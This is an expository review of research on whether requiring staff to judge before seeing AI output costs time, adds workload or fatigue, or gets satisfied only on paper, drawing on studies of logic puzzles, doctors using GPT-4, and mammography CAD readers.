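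It is less certain that the timer caused the gap between the two orders, because the gap could be significant with a timer and non-significant without one even if the timer had no effect on it. The standard errors in the second experiment imply that the two gaps differ by 11 seconds, give or take about 17. A larger experiment might find that answering first also takes several seconds longer without a timer.

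### How a deadline opens the gap

With no timer, people who had the AI's recommendation in view were only ten seconds faster than people without AI, which suggests that many still worked through the puzzle. Under time pressure, they cut their time from 76 to 41 seconds, and their overreliance rose from 41% to 59%. People who judged before seeing the recommendation cut their time from 79 to 55 seconds, and their overreliance rose less, from 36% to 44%. People who had the recommendation in view probably saved some of their time under pressure by accepting it without checking.

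Accuracy hardly differed between the orders, even though overreliance did. The AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best on 40% of puzzles, so the 15-point difference in overreliance under time pressure meant about six more flawed answers per hundred puzzles. Second-best answers still earned half a point. Following the AI also prevented some mistakes, since people who worked under time pressure without AI scored only 0.51. Relying on the AI this much would be less worthwhile if the AI were weaker, or if a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good.

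The timer may also have contributed to the gap. Participants had 60 seconds per puzzle with concurrent display, but 60 plus 20 in the human-first order, and people who pace themselves by a clock would probably take longer when they have more time. Swaroop and colleagues did not test a human-first order with a 60-second limit for both steps combined, so the experiment can't separate the time people needed for the second step from the time they took because it was available.

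The gap probably varies between people too. Those who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the second experiment tended to do so in the second half, and someone who habitually accepts recommendations can lose more time by having to answer first. Swaroop and colleagues report that people who overrelied more were faster. But the correlation they give under time pressure, −0.04, is much too weak to be significant among 138 people, so it can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

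Puzzles differ from professional work in ways that could change these times. All the information was on the screen, participants needed no prior knowledge, and the AI's explanation was easy to verify. If checking a recommendation had taken as long as solving the puzzle, showing the recommendation alongside the puzzle might not have saved careful people any time.

### Cutting time before or after the first answer

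In a human-first workflow, a deadline can limit the time people have to give their first answer or the time they have to weigh the AI's suggestion, and the two affect people differently. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) applied these limits separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants did spatial reasoning tasks and estimated the number of objects.

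Limiting the time before the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. Giving participants longer to consider the AI's suggestions afterward had a clearer effect. They followed the suggestions more often, though on the whole they kept their first answers. A department that asks staff to answer first but hurries them through the AI's output therefore risks underreliance, because they would have too little time to learn from a correct suggestion.

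With concurrent display, time pressure seems to push people the other way, towards the AI. The puzzle results show this, and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a similar but smaller change among people estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI's advice) to 1 (complete agreement), they averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Each figure is a plain average over 280 estimates, with good and bad advice counted together.

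When the total time is fixed, asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer can't make the work take longer, so any loss shows up in the quality of the work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a company's offer to clean up polluted water. Each person had to write an essay explaining whether the city council should accept the offer, with either 10 or 30 minutes for the task. In a pilot with no time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes.

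Some participants could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of their time, some only in the last third and some not at all. The chatbot used a large language model and had all the documents loaded. Access only in the last third resembles a human-first workflow, although nobody had to record a decision before the chatbot became available.

Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did best, averaging 3.80 points with early access and 3.49 with continuous access. People without it averaged 2.75, and those with late access scored lowest. With 30 minutes, people who had begun on their own tended to write better essays. The interaction between when people got access and how much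 time they had was statistically clear, although Zhi and colleagues describe the advantage of working alone first in the longer session as a trend.

In the short session, people with late access had only about three minutes to read the chatbot's answers and rework their essays. The scoring may also have favoured early access under time pressure, because it counted arguments, which a chatbot with access to every document can supply quickly. People who had the chatbot from the start benefited little from more time, and even with 30 minutes they remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

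### Doctors consulting a language model

The most recent comparison of the two orders among professionals found a modest delay. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. They worked between December 2024 and January 2025 with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's.

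In one group, 27 doctors pasted each case into the system at the start and could use its analysis while writing their answers, which is close to concurrent display. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as medical databases. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's response, and revised or kept their answers.

The average time per case was 631 seconds with the AI from the start and 688 seconds in the human-first order. The difference of 57 seconds, or 9%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). It grew to 92 seconds and became significant (p = 0.016) when Everett and colleagues left out six human-first doctors who had not followed the instructions. They chose that analysis after the trial, and removing people from only one group can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

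Both p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers compared the times with a t-test on individual cases. That test treats cases as independent, but each doctor completed several, and a slow doctor is likely to be slow on all of them. The researchers did allow for differences between doctors when analysing accuracy, their main outcome.

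Doctors who had the AI from the start completed 4.0 cases each and those in the human-first order completed 3.4, or 15% fewer, which is consistent with the average times. An hour is too short to measure throughput precisely, and the researchers had told everyone to put quality before quantity.

The human-first doctors seriously considered the AI's output. A third of them had no further conversation with the system after pasting in the required material, but all of these doctors still changed some part of an answer. After the doctors saw the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the human-first cases and fell in 12. This second step was much more active than the one in the veterinary experiment, which probably accounts for some of the extra time.

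The extra time gave no advantage over seeing the AI's analysis from the start. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after, while those who had it from the start scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant, but the doctors with early access scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about 90%, so relying on it was usually the right choice, as it was for hurried puzzle solvers.

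The 57 seconds are hard to attribute to answering first because the trial changed more than the order. The human-first doctors automatically received a table comparing their reasoning with the AI's, but it was optional for the others. Reading that table would have added time even for a doctor who changed nothing.

Pasting the doctor's initial judgment into the AI also made its second opinion less independent. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the human-first cases. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, its list contained all three of a human-first doctor's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time. The doctor's answers evidently influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. A service can avoid this by generating the AI's output before the system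 receives the doctor's answers.

### When the first answer costs time

The puzzle experiments included people who worked without AI. Comparing the human-first group with them helps to separate the time that group failed to save during the examination from the time it spent on the AI's output afterwards. In the untimed shifts of the first experiment, people who saw the AI's output concurrently were 15 seconds faster than those working alone, and people in the human-first group were 2 seconds slower. Nearly all of the 17-second gap between the two AI groups was therefore a saving that the human-first group missed.

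Under a deadline, concurrent display saved only 2 seconds in the first experiment and 3 in the second, because people without AI were already rushing. Most of the gap between concurrent display and the human-first order came from the step after the first answer, which added 15 and 11 seconds. This breakdown is rough because it compares different people and the no-AI groups were small. Without timers in the second experiment, the human-first order was 7 seconds faster than working alone. This may be chance, or people may put less work into a first answer when they know help is coming.

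AI output shortens a search most when people skip whatever it has not marked. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people searched sleep recordings for arousals (brief disturbances of sleep), with AI marks either available from the start or shown later as a quality check. One user came to trust the AI enough to examine only the events it suggested. A human-first rule would add a lot of time for that person, who would have to go back to examining the whole recording. It would add much less for someone who checks every stretch anyway.

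The same study found that people took notably longer to use AI output with explanations than output without them, whether they saw it from the start or only after giving their own answer, although they sped up as they became familiar with the explanations. More detailed output can therefore add time in either order, but it widens the gap between them only if it adds more time when people see it after answering than when they see it from the start.

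A human-first rule is likely to add the most time where staff work to a deadline, the AI's marks let them search less, and they review its output properly after answering. Where staff have enough time and would check the AI's output carefully in either order, the added time may be too small to detect. It may also be small where staff barely look at the output after answering, but then the service benefits little from the AI. Total reading time can't distinguish these two situations. A service can log when staff click to reveal the AI's output, as Fogliato and colleagues did with radiologists, and measure the time spent before and after.

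## Mental workload and fatigue

When staff complain that a human-first workflow is tiring, they may mean that it takes longer, that it feels harder, or that they make more mistakes by the end of a shift. These don't always go together. The veterinary radiologists, for example, felt that the AI helped them less in the human-first order, although both groups took about the same time. No known study follows readers for hours in both orders. The evidence on effort therefore comes from short experiments, and the best evidence on fatigue comes from people working without AI.

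### Measuring effort and decline

To measure how hard a task feels, researchers usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After the task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how poorly they think they did. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used the questionnaire.

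In the original scoring, people also compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and each scale's weight is the number of times a person chose it:

Workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose a reader rates mental demand at 80 out of 100, effort at 70, frustration at 60, time pressure at 50, poor performance at 30 and physical demand at 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 66, but the plain average is 50. Many researchers use the plain average, so a service should pick one method and keep to it.

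People fill in the questionnaire from memory after the task, so a single score at the end of a shift combines effort from the first hour with effort from the last. A service that wants to track how effort builds up has to give the questionnaire more than once during the shift.

To measure decline, researchers compare errors and speed at different points in a session, counting from the last break, and routine records are enough for this. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) used four years of reporting times from one English screening centre, where seven readers had examined more than 170,000 cases. They counted any gap of over an hour as a break. Readers recalled more women for further tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. This comparison is fair only if early and late cases are equally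 difficult, which may not be true if readers put hard cases aside for later.

### A required answer, a wait and a button

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known study of effort in this field, tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are interface rules that make people think before they can accept AI output. One was a human-first workflow, which required people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion and displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. The third showed the suggestion only if people clicked a button.

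The participants were 199 online workers in the United States. They looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block.

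Buçinca and colleagues compared the forcing designs with two designs that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these two also showed a warning when the AI was uncertain. Other participants worked without AI. Ratings in the table run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Measure | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
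| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | not applicable | 3.91 | 3.72 |

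Forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points, but people without AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't improve overall results. The table implies that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing apparently led them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

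The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, so the experiment can't show whether requiring an answer works better than a delay or a button.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only in part. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance, and the difficulty ratings were almost identical. The correlations support the conclusion more strongly. When the AI was wrong, performance was better where trust and liking were lower, and people identified the right ingredient more often where they found the task harder. But people who distrust AI may check it more carefully whichever design they use, which could partly explain these correlations.

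The similar difficulty ratings are still surprising, because people who had to answer first began with the same task as those without AI, who found it the hardest. Perhaps seeing the AI's suggestion afterwards made the task seem easier. The average rating for forcing also includes people who only had to wait or click a button. A single question about difficulty is also a crude measure of effort.

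A more recent experiment used most of the NASA-TLX. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Workload ratings did not differ significantly among the four groups.

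That result is weak evidence that forcing adds no effort. The groups had only 45 to 60 people each, and the questions appeared after the AI's plan, so nobody had to work out an answer alone. The extra questions also had no clear benefit. People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who considered changes to the steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no extra questions.

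### Staff who did not choose the rule

Some people enjoy hard thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and divided their participants at the median. On questions where the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on the trait, and from 3% to 6% among the others. Only the increase among high scorers was statistically significant.

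Buçinca and colleagues therefore warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. Their other results make this less certain. For the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, correct answers rose by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group, both significant increases. They report no direct test of whether the benefit differed between the groups.

People high in need for cognition seemed to gain most from forcing but also liked it least. Their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 and their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while the other group's ratings hardly changed. Conscientious, intellectually curious staff may therefore be the ones who object to a rule that asks them to think first, although a manager might expect them to welcome it. Perhaps they feel that they already think about each case and that the rule only gets in their way.

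The online workers had also signed up for a 15-minute task, tried each design on 13 questions and could win a bonus for doing well. Employees face the same rule every working day and can't opt out. Buçinca and colleagues worry that people will refuse to adopt systems with forcing functions. Where use is compulsory, people are more likely to resist by complaining, resigning or rushing their first answers.

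Asking staff which design they prefer won't identify the one that works best. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people found the questions about changed steps more helpful, but the group that answered only those questions missed the most errors. Staff opinion is still useful for predicting whether people will keep to the rule. A service could also give people more say over the rest of their work, such as when they take breaks. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) lists a lack of control over clinical workflow among the established causes of burnout.

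### Hours of reading without AI

Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, which led to the idea that attention fades during long searches. In later experiments, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement.

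In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) looked for the same decline in a very large trial in English breast screening. Two readers examine every mammogram there, usually working through a batch of cases in the same order. If both tire as they go, both perform worst on the same women's mammograms. The trial randomly assigned batches so that the second reader followed either the same order as the first or the reverse. Reversing the order meant that at least one reader would be fairly fresh for each woman. The trial did not involve AI.

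The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the reading orders were reversed and 0.87% when they matched. Recalls and disagreements between readers were also about the same. Within individual readers, detection did not change between the first and the 40th case, but the share of women recalled fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

The median batch had 35 cases, and 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to develop. The researchers did not record working hours, breaks or how tired readers felt.

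Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, partly addressed this problem by joining consecutive batches from the same trial into longer sessions. A session ended when a reader entered no decision for at least 20 minutes. This let them follow readers through as many as 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours.

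| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

Readers became a quarter faster during a session and raised fewer false alarms, with no detectable fall in the share of cancers they found. The pattern was the same when the order of cases was reversed, which helps to rule out the possibility that the later cases were simply easier. Speeding up during a session is therefore not in itself a sign of fatigue.

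The researchers suggest that readers grow more reluctant to recall women and end their search sooner, while their ability to recognise cancer stays the same. They offer the same explanation for a less reassuring Norwegian study, in which 148 radiologists had 19% fewer false alarms over their first 100 cases, relative to their first ten, but also found about 5% fewer cancers. English readers spend longer on each case, so they may be able to speed up more before they miss anything.

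Breaks also had a drawback. Readers recalled the most women for further tests at the start of the day, and somewhat fewer after a short break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting screening staff work uninterrupted for as long as they choose.

The English readers set their own pace and could stop when they felt tired, so these findings may not apply to staff with a fixed quota. In an airport study the researchers cite, baggage screeners showed little decline at low and medium workloads but did decline when bags came quickly.

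For a human-first workflow, this is good evidence that experts can make careful unaided judgments for two hours. It doesn't cover the second look at each case after the AI's output appears, or how well people keep checking AI output that is on the screen from the start.

### Surveys of burnout

Surveys cover longer periods than experiments, but they have not distinguished between judging before seeing the AI's answer and judging after. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China in 2023. It counted radiologists as burned out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or on detachment from patients. After the groups were weighted to make them comparable, 40.9% of regular AI users were burned out, compared with 38.6% of the rest.

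It is unclear whether AI use causes burnout. Busy departments may adopt AI because their staff are already overworked. Before weighting, AI users worked a median of 45 hours a week and interpreted 131 images a day, compared with 40 hours and 100 images for non-users. Weighting can only correct for differences the researchers measured. The link between AI use and burnout was stronger among radiologists who were less accepting of AI, which is a reason for caution about imposing any AI workflow on reluctant staff.

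By contrast, another Chinese survey, by Fang's team, found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Parikh and Lexa reviewed both surveys and concluded that the evidence is too limited and conflicting to settle whether AI reduces burnout. Fang's team might also have found less burnout because the most exhausted radiologists had already left.

Parikh and Lexa write that some radiologists now add a statement to their reports explaining why they disagree with the AI's false alarms, which slows them down and causes resentment. A human-first workflow could easily make this strain worse, because a service that demands written reasons whenever the initial judgment and the AI's output differ would make the extra work routine.

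### More tiring, or better for attention?

A required judgment could tire people because it adds work. In the lung studies that used the same readers in both orders, human-first reading took 63 to 129 seconds longer per scan, or 42 to 86 minutes over 40 scans. If the service reduces the daily quota accordingly, staff may end the day no more tired than before. Otherwise they have to take shorter breaks, work a longer day or take less care with each case.

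The opposite view is that checking AI output wears attention down. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, an essay on the design of review work, describes a reviewer approving the fortieth AI-generated proposal of the day because the previous thirty-nine looked fine. When the AI is nearly always right, people have little reason to keep checking carefully. The essay recommends recording a provisional judgment first, so that each case requires some thought.

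This is plausible, but the essay relies on general research into monitoring tasks, and the mammography results show that such research can fail to predict what experts do at work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, gives more direct evidence of reduced effort. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The shorter time may be sensible, because normal examinations are usually easier. The figures also don't show whether readers gave tagged examinations less attention as the day went on.

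People who judge before they see the AI's answer might feel more tired at the end of the day and still catch more of the AI's mistakes. That benefit could fade during a shift if tired staff start recording their judgments with little thought.

### What to record over a shift

A service can investigate this by having the same people work in each order on different days, with the same caseload, break rules and mix of cases. Software should shuffle the cases so that difficult ones don't collect at one end of the session. For each case, it should log:

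- when the person opened the case, entered the initial judgment, revealed the AI's output and made the final decision
- the initial judgment, the AI's output and the final decision
- the number of cases since the last break, the length of that break and the hours worked so far

On days when staff see the AI's answer from the start, there is no initial judgment or reveal to log. Staff should also fill in the NASA-TLX at the middle and end of some shifts, both when they judge first and when they see the AI's answer from the start.

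The patterns to look for are changes between the early and late parts of a session:

| Change late in the session | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Effort ratings rise and final decisions get worse, more so on human-first days | The added work is tiring people |
| People accept more wrong AI output on concurrent days, but not on human-first days | Judging first is protecting their attention |
| People work faster in both orders and are just as accurate | They are settling into the task |
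| Initial judgments become quicker and less accurate, and people switch to the AI's answer more often | Staff are putting less into the first answer |

Accuracy is hard to measure because serious errors are rare. The English trial's planners calculated that they needed almost 1.1 million women to detect one extra cancer per 2,000. A single hospital would take too long to see that many. Airport security gets round the problem by inserting simulated threats among real bags. A service could likewise insert old cases with a known answer, including some that the AI got wrong.

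Suppose each session contains four cases with wrong AI output, two early and two late, and people accept 40% of the early ones and 50% of the late ones. The service would need about 384 early cases and 384 late ones, or 192 sessions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase in one order. Ten people doing one session a day would take about four weeks. Showing that acceptance rises by 10 points more in one order than in the other would take about twice as many sessions in each. These figures treat every case as independent. A real trial would need more sessions because some people accept AI output more readily than others.

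## Checking whether the first answer is a real judgment

A time-stamped initial judgment proves that somebody entered an answer before the AI's output appeared, but not that they examined the case. People can satisfy a human-first rule in several ways without examining the case. A service needs to know which ones people are using, because they leave different traces in the log and call for different remedies.

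### How people keep the rule on paper

The most obvious failure is a perfunctory first answer. A careful answer requires a full examination, and people lose nothing by entering a wrong one because they can revise it a moment later. They are more tempted to skip the examination when the queue is long and the AI is usually right.

If the form opens with answers already filled in, people can also leave the defaults unchanged. This takes no clicks, and where most cases are normal and the default is "normal", the entry will usually be correct.

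Some people look at the AI's output early, which shortens their search because they know where to look. Software can hide the output until the person has locked an answer, but people may still learn what the AI found in other ways. For example, a worklist that puts AI-flagged cases at the top reveals the flag before anyone opens the case.

Others do examine the case, but less thoroughly, because they know a second look is coming. The pathologist in Browning's evaluation did something like this when recording a doubtful focus as benign, expecting the AI to flag it. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it fails when the AI misses the same thing.

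People can also judge a case properly and then ignore the AI, because the case already feels finished, many of the AI's alarms are false, and revising the answer leaves a record that the first one was wrong. A check on first answers alone will miss this, because the initial judgment is real even though the AI no longer contributes anything.

Compulsory follow-up work gives people another reason to enter something other than their own judgment. In Browning's human-first phase, people who disagreed with the AI had to order a stain or consult a colleague, so someone in a hurry could avoid the extra work by guessing the AI's answer and entering that.

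### What radiologists did with CAD marks

The most direct evidence comes from mammography. Manufacturers designed computer-aided detection (CAD) as a second reader, so radiologists were supposed to read the whole examination before looking at the software's marks. In *Actual versus intended use of CAD systems in the clinical environment*, Zheng, Chough and colleagues (2006) observed how ten experienced radiologists used the software while reading 635 examinations in their ordinary clinical work.

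The radiologists departed furthest from the rule when they looked for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. Only a few systematically went over every image with a magnifying glass. Most used the CAD marks almost as a pre-screening tool and largely disregarded unmarked areas. When the software had marked a cluster of specks, they went on to search the complete set of images for more clusters less than 15% of the time. Three radiologists did most of the careful searches. They said, without being asked, that they knew they were exceptions and believed they were slower than their colleagues.

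With masses, which are larger lumps, most of the radiologists often discarded the software's marks, particularly when a mark appeared in only one view of the breast. So the same people, using the same software on the same images, relied on it too early when looking for specks but gave it little weight when judging masses. This is probably because searching for specks is tedious and masses are easier to see unaided. An audit that combines all findings could average the two habits and make the radiologists' use of the software look sensible.

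The radiologists behaved this way with researchers watching, so they may have followed the rule even less closely when unobserved. CAD relied on them to follow an instruction. If the software had instead withheld its marks until they locked in an answer, the same wish to avoid a tedious search might have led them to enter perfunctory answers.

Specialists at the time evidently thought the instruction needed repeating. In Health Imaging's *Breast CAD Sharpens Mammo Practice*, the radiologist Philpotts advises colleagues never to use CAD first, and her colleague Destounis describes reading the mammogram, then the CAD marks, then the mammogram again.

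In a British project, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, spent about a month in total observing readers in a trial and in everyday screening. The trial's organisers had told readers to use the tool's marks only to direct their attention, and to decide for themselves whether a marked feature was serious enough to recall the woman for more tests. Some readers nevertheless used the marks to make that decision. One said she would probably have let a case go without the mark but would now recall it. Others treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall.

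Alberdi and colleagues then tested what happens when CAD misses cancers. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that CAD had missed. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Twenty readers with CAD caught 61% of the remaining cancers, while 19 comparable readers without it caught 73%. The 12-point loss shows how much harm CAD's misses can do, but it doesn't measure CAD's overall effect, because the test set contained far more CAD errors than everyday work does.

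Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence that the readers with CAD had stopped searching properly, though they could not rule it out. They think it plausible that readers noticed an ambiguous feature, were unsure about it and dismissed it because it had no mark. Most mammograms carried marks, so the absence of marks was informative, and relying on it was usually right. If this explanation is correct, those readers would have passed a test based on time or effort, even though they had not settled on a judgment of their own before seeing the software's output.

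A locked answer would have preserved that judgment, though the software might still have influenced it. Readers came to believe they knew which features the software would mark, and someone who can predict the AI's answer can take it into account without seeing it.

### Rejecting the output is not the same as ignoring it

At a 2006 radiology meeting, Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago reported that radiologists in a 300-case study had dismissed 70% of correct CAD marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. The British trial's results also suggest that readers dismissed correct marks. Its 50 readers made 741 wrong decisions about cancers when they worked without CAD, and 314 of those decisions were about cancers that the software marked correctly. If readers had acted on every correct mark without doing worse elsewhere, they would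 have caught 10.5 percentage points more of the cancers, but the trial found no significant improvement.

These radiologists may still have looked at the marks. In the clinical records that Schwartz and colleagues analysed, reading time rose with the number of marks, which they note does not support Fenton's earlier suggestion that many radiologists ignore CAD. Nishikawa's radiologists mistakenly believed that the marked cancers were benign, and Alberdi's readers sometimes struggled to tell correct marks from false ones. Reminding people to look at the output won't help those who have looked and drawn the wrong conclusion. They need practice on cases with known outcomes.

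Hospitals had little outside pressure to check any of this. *Quality assurance and training procedures for computer-aided detection and diagnosis systems* (2013) notes that there were no quality assurance requirements for CAD in clinical use at the time, and warns that improper use could lower performance.

### When one answer means more work

A large experiment shows how small burdens can steer people's answers, although it tested an AI-first workflow. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a value attributed to an AI, and the workers judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors. Everyone saw ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong value.

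Half the workers could just mark a value as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those who had to supply a correction marked fewer values as incorrect and missed more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a regression that adjusted for other differences between workers, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

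Beck and colleagues conclude that the requirement reduced engagement. Their figures show that people avoided the answer that took more work, but it is harder to say whether they also thought less. Having to find the right value may have made some people check more carefully before they called the AI wrong, which would explain why they rejected fewer correct values.

Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if their accuracy was in the top tenth. Their results were no better than the other workers', although a larger or more attainable bonus might have worked.

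A human-first form should require the same amount of work for every initial answer. If "abnormal" leads to a page of further questions and "normal" leads to none, hurried staff have a reason to choose "normal". Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections. A human-first service could similarly postpone the detailed questions until after the final decision, so that the first answer doesn't affect which questions people have to answer.

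Survey researchers have long known about this behaviour. Beck and colleagues note that people tend to avoid an answer once they learn that it brings follow-up questions. Hospitals provide two analogies, though neither involves AI. Some clinical software makes doctors type a reason before they can override a drug warning, but if the field accepts any text, they can enter just a full stop. A surgical team can tick every item on a safety checklist without carrying out the checks. In both cases the record can be complete even though nobody has done the work. The percentage of cases with an initial judgment is an equally poor measure of compliance, because it will always be 100% if the software requires an entry.

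### Defaults that may be true, and people missing from the data

In the veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the likelihood slider for each finding started at 0% and every yes-or-no answer started at "no". About three quarters of the recorded likelihoods were 0%, so it looks as if participants often neglected to move the slider.

Only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, or about 7%. A perfect radiologist who was certain about every absent finding would have left 93% of the sliders at 0%. The real radiologists called 14% of findings present but moved the slider on about 25%, so on roughly one finding in nine they must have entered some likelihood for something they judged absent. That suggests they deliberated over at least part of the form. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether an untouched slider meant certainty or a wish to save time, so they compared likelihoods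 only for findings that the radiologists had marked as present.

A form with blank fields would remove the ambiguity, but at one second per click, 33 compulsory answers would add over half a minute to every image. A single "no other findings" button is a quicker compromise that records a deliberate act, although people can come to press it out of habit. The software can also log which fields a person opened or changed, so an auditor can at least tell a confirmed "no" from an untouched one.

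Published experiments can mislead in a different way, because researchers often exclude people who don't take the task seriously. Swaroop and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than three seconds on at least three of their logic puzzles, and anyone who took far longer on one puzzle than on the rest. This removed 4 people from the first experiment and 12 from the second, or 2% and 4% of those who had passed the practice questions. The researchers don't report how many of these people were too fast and how many were too slow.

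Such exclusions make sense for a study of how people use AI advice, but they remove the rushing that a service might want to measure. The low percentages are also weak evidence that rushing is rare, because about a fifth of the recruits had already failed the practice questions and left, and because the rule was lenient. In the first experiment, average times ranged from 39 to 65 seconds per puzzle, yet someone who guessed after five seconds would have passed. If the three seconds covered the whole puzzle, a person could have entered a random first answer, spent ten seconds reading the AI's recommendation and stayed in the data.

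Professionals don't always follow the instructions either. In the trial with American doctors, the estimated delay from judging first was longer when the researchers excluded the six who had not followed the instructions. A service that plans its staffing around the longer delay is assuming that everyone will comply.

### What an audit should compare

An audit needs a baseline of the answers the same staff give when they know no AI output will follow. Auditors can get one by picking a small random sample of everyday cases and telling staff, before they open each one, that they will decide it alone. The notice has to come first because staff who still expect help may examine the case less thoroughly, and the baseline would then include the lack of effort that the audit is meant to detect. A colleague can compare the AI's output with the decision afterwards, so every patient still gets the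 check.

The audit also needs a source of correct answers, such as biopsy results, follow-up or an expert panel. The final decision in the workflow can't be used for this, because the AI has influenced it.

With these in place, the service can compare several things:

- how long each person takes to enter a first answer, set against their own unaided times
- whether they take longer on cases that colleagues also find slow
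- how accurate the first answers are, for normal and abnormal cases separately
- how often people revise after the reveal, in which direction, and how long they look at the output

Time alone is a weak test of whether someone made a real judgment. Beck's workers averaged 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and the total time a person spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. In the regression, slower workers did let fewer errors through, but timing could not have identified the careless individuals. Variation in a person's time between cases is more informative, because someone who is examining the cases will usually slow down for difficult ones, while someone who is clicking through spends the same few seconds on each.

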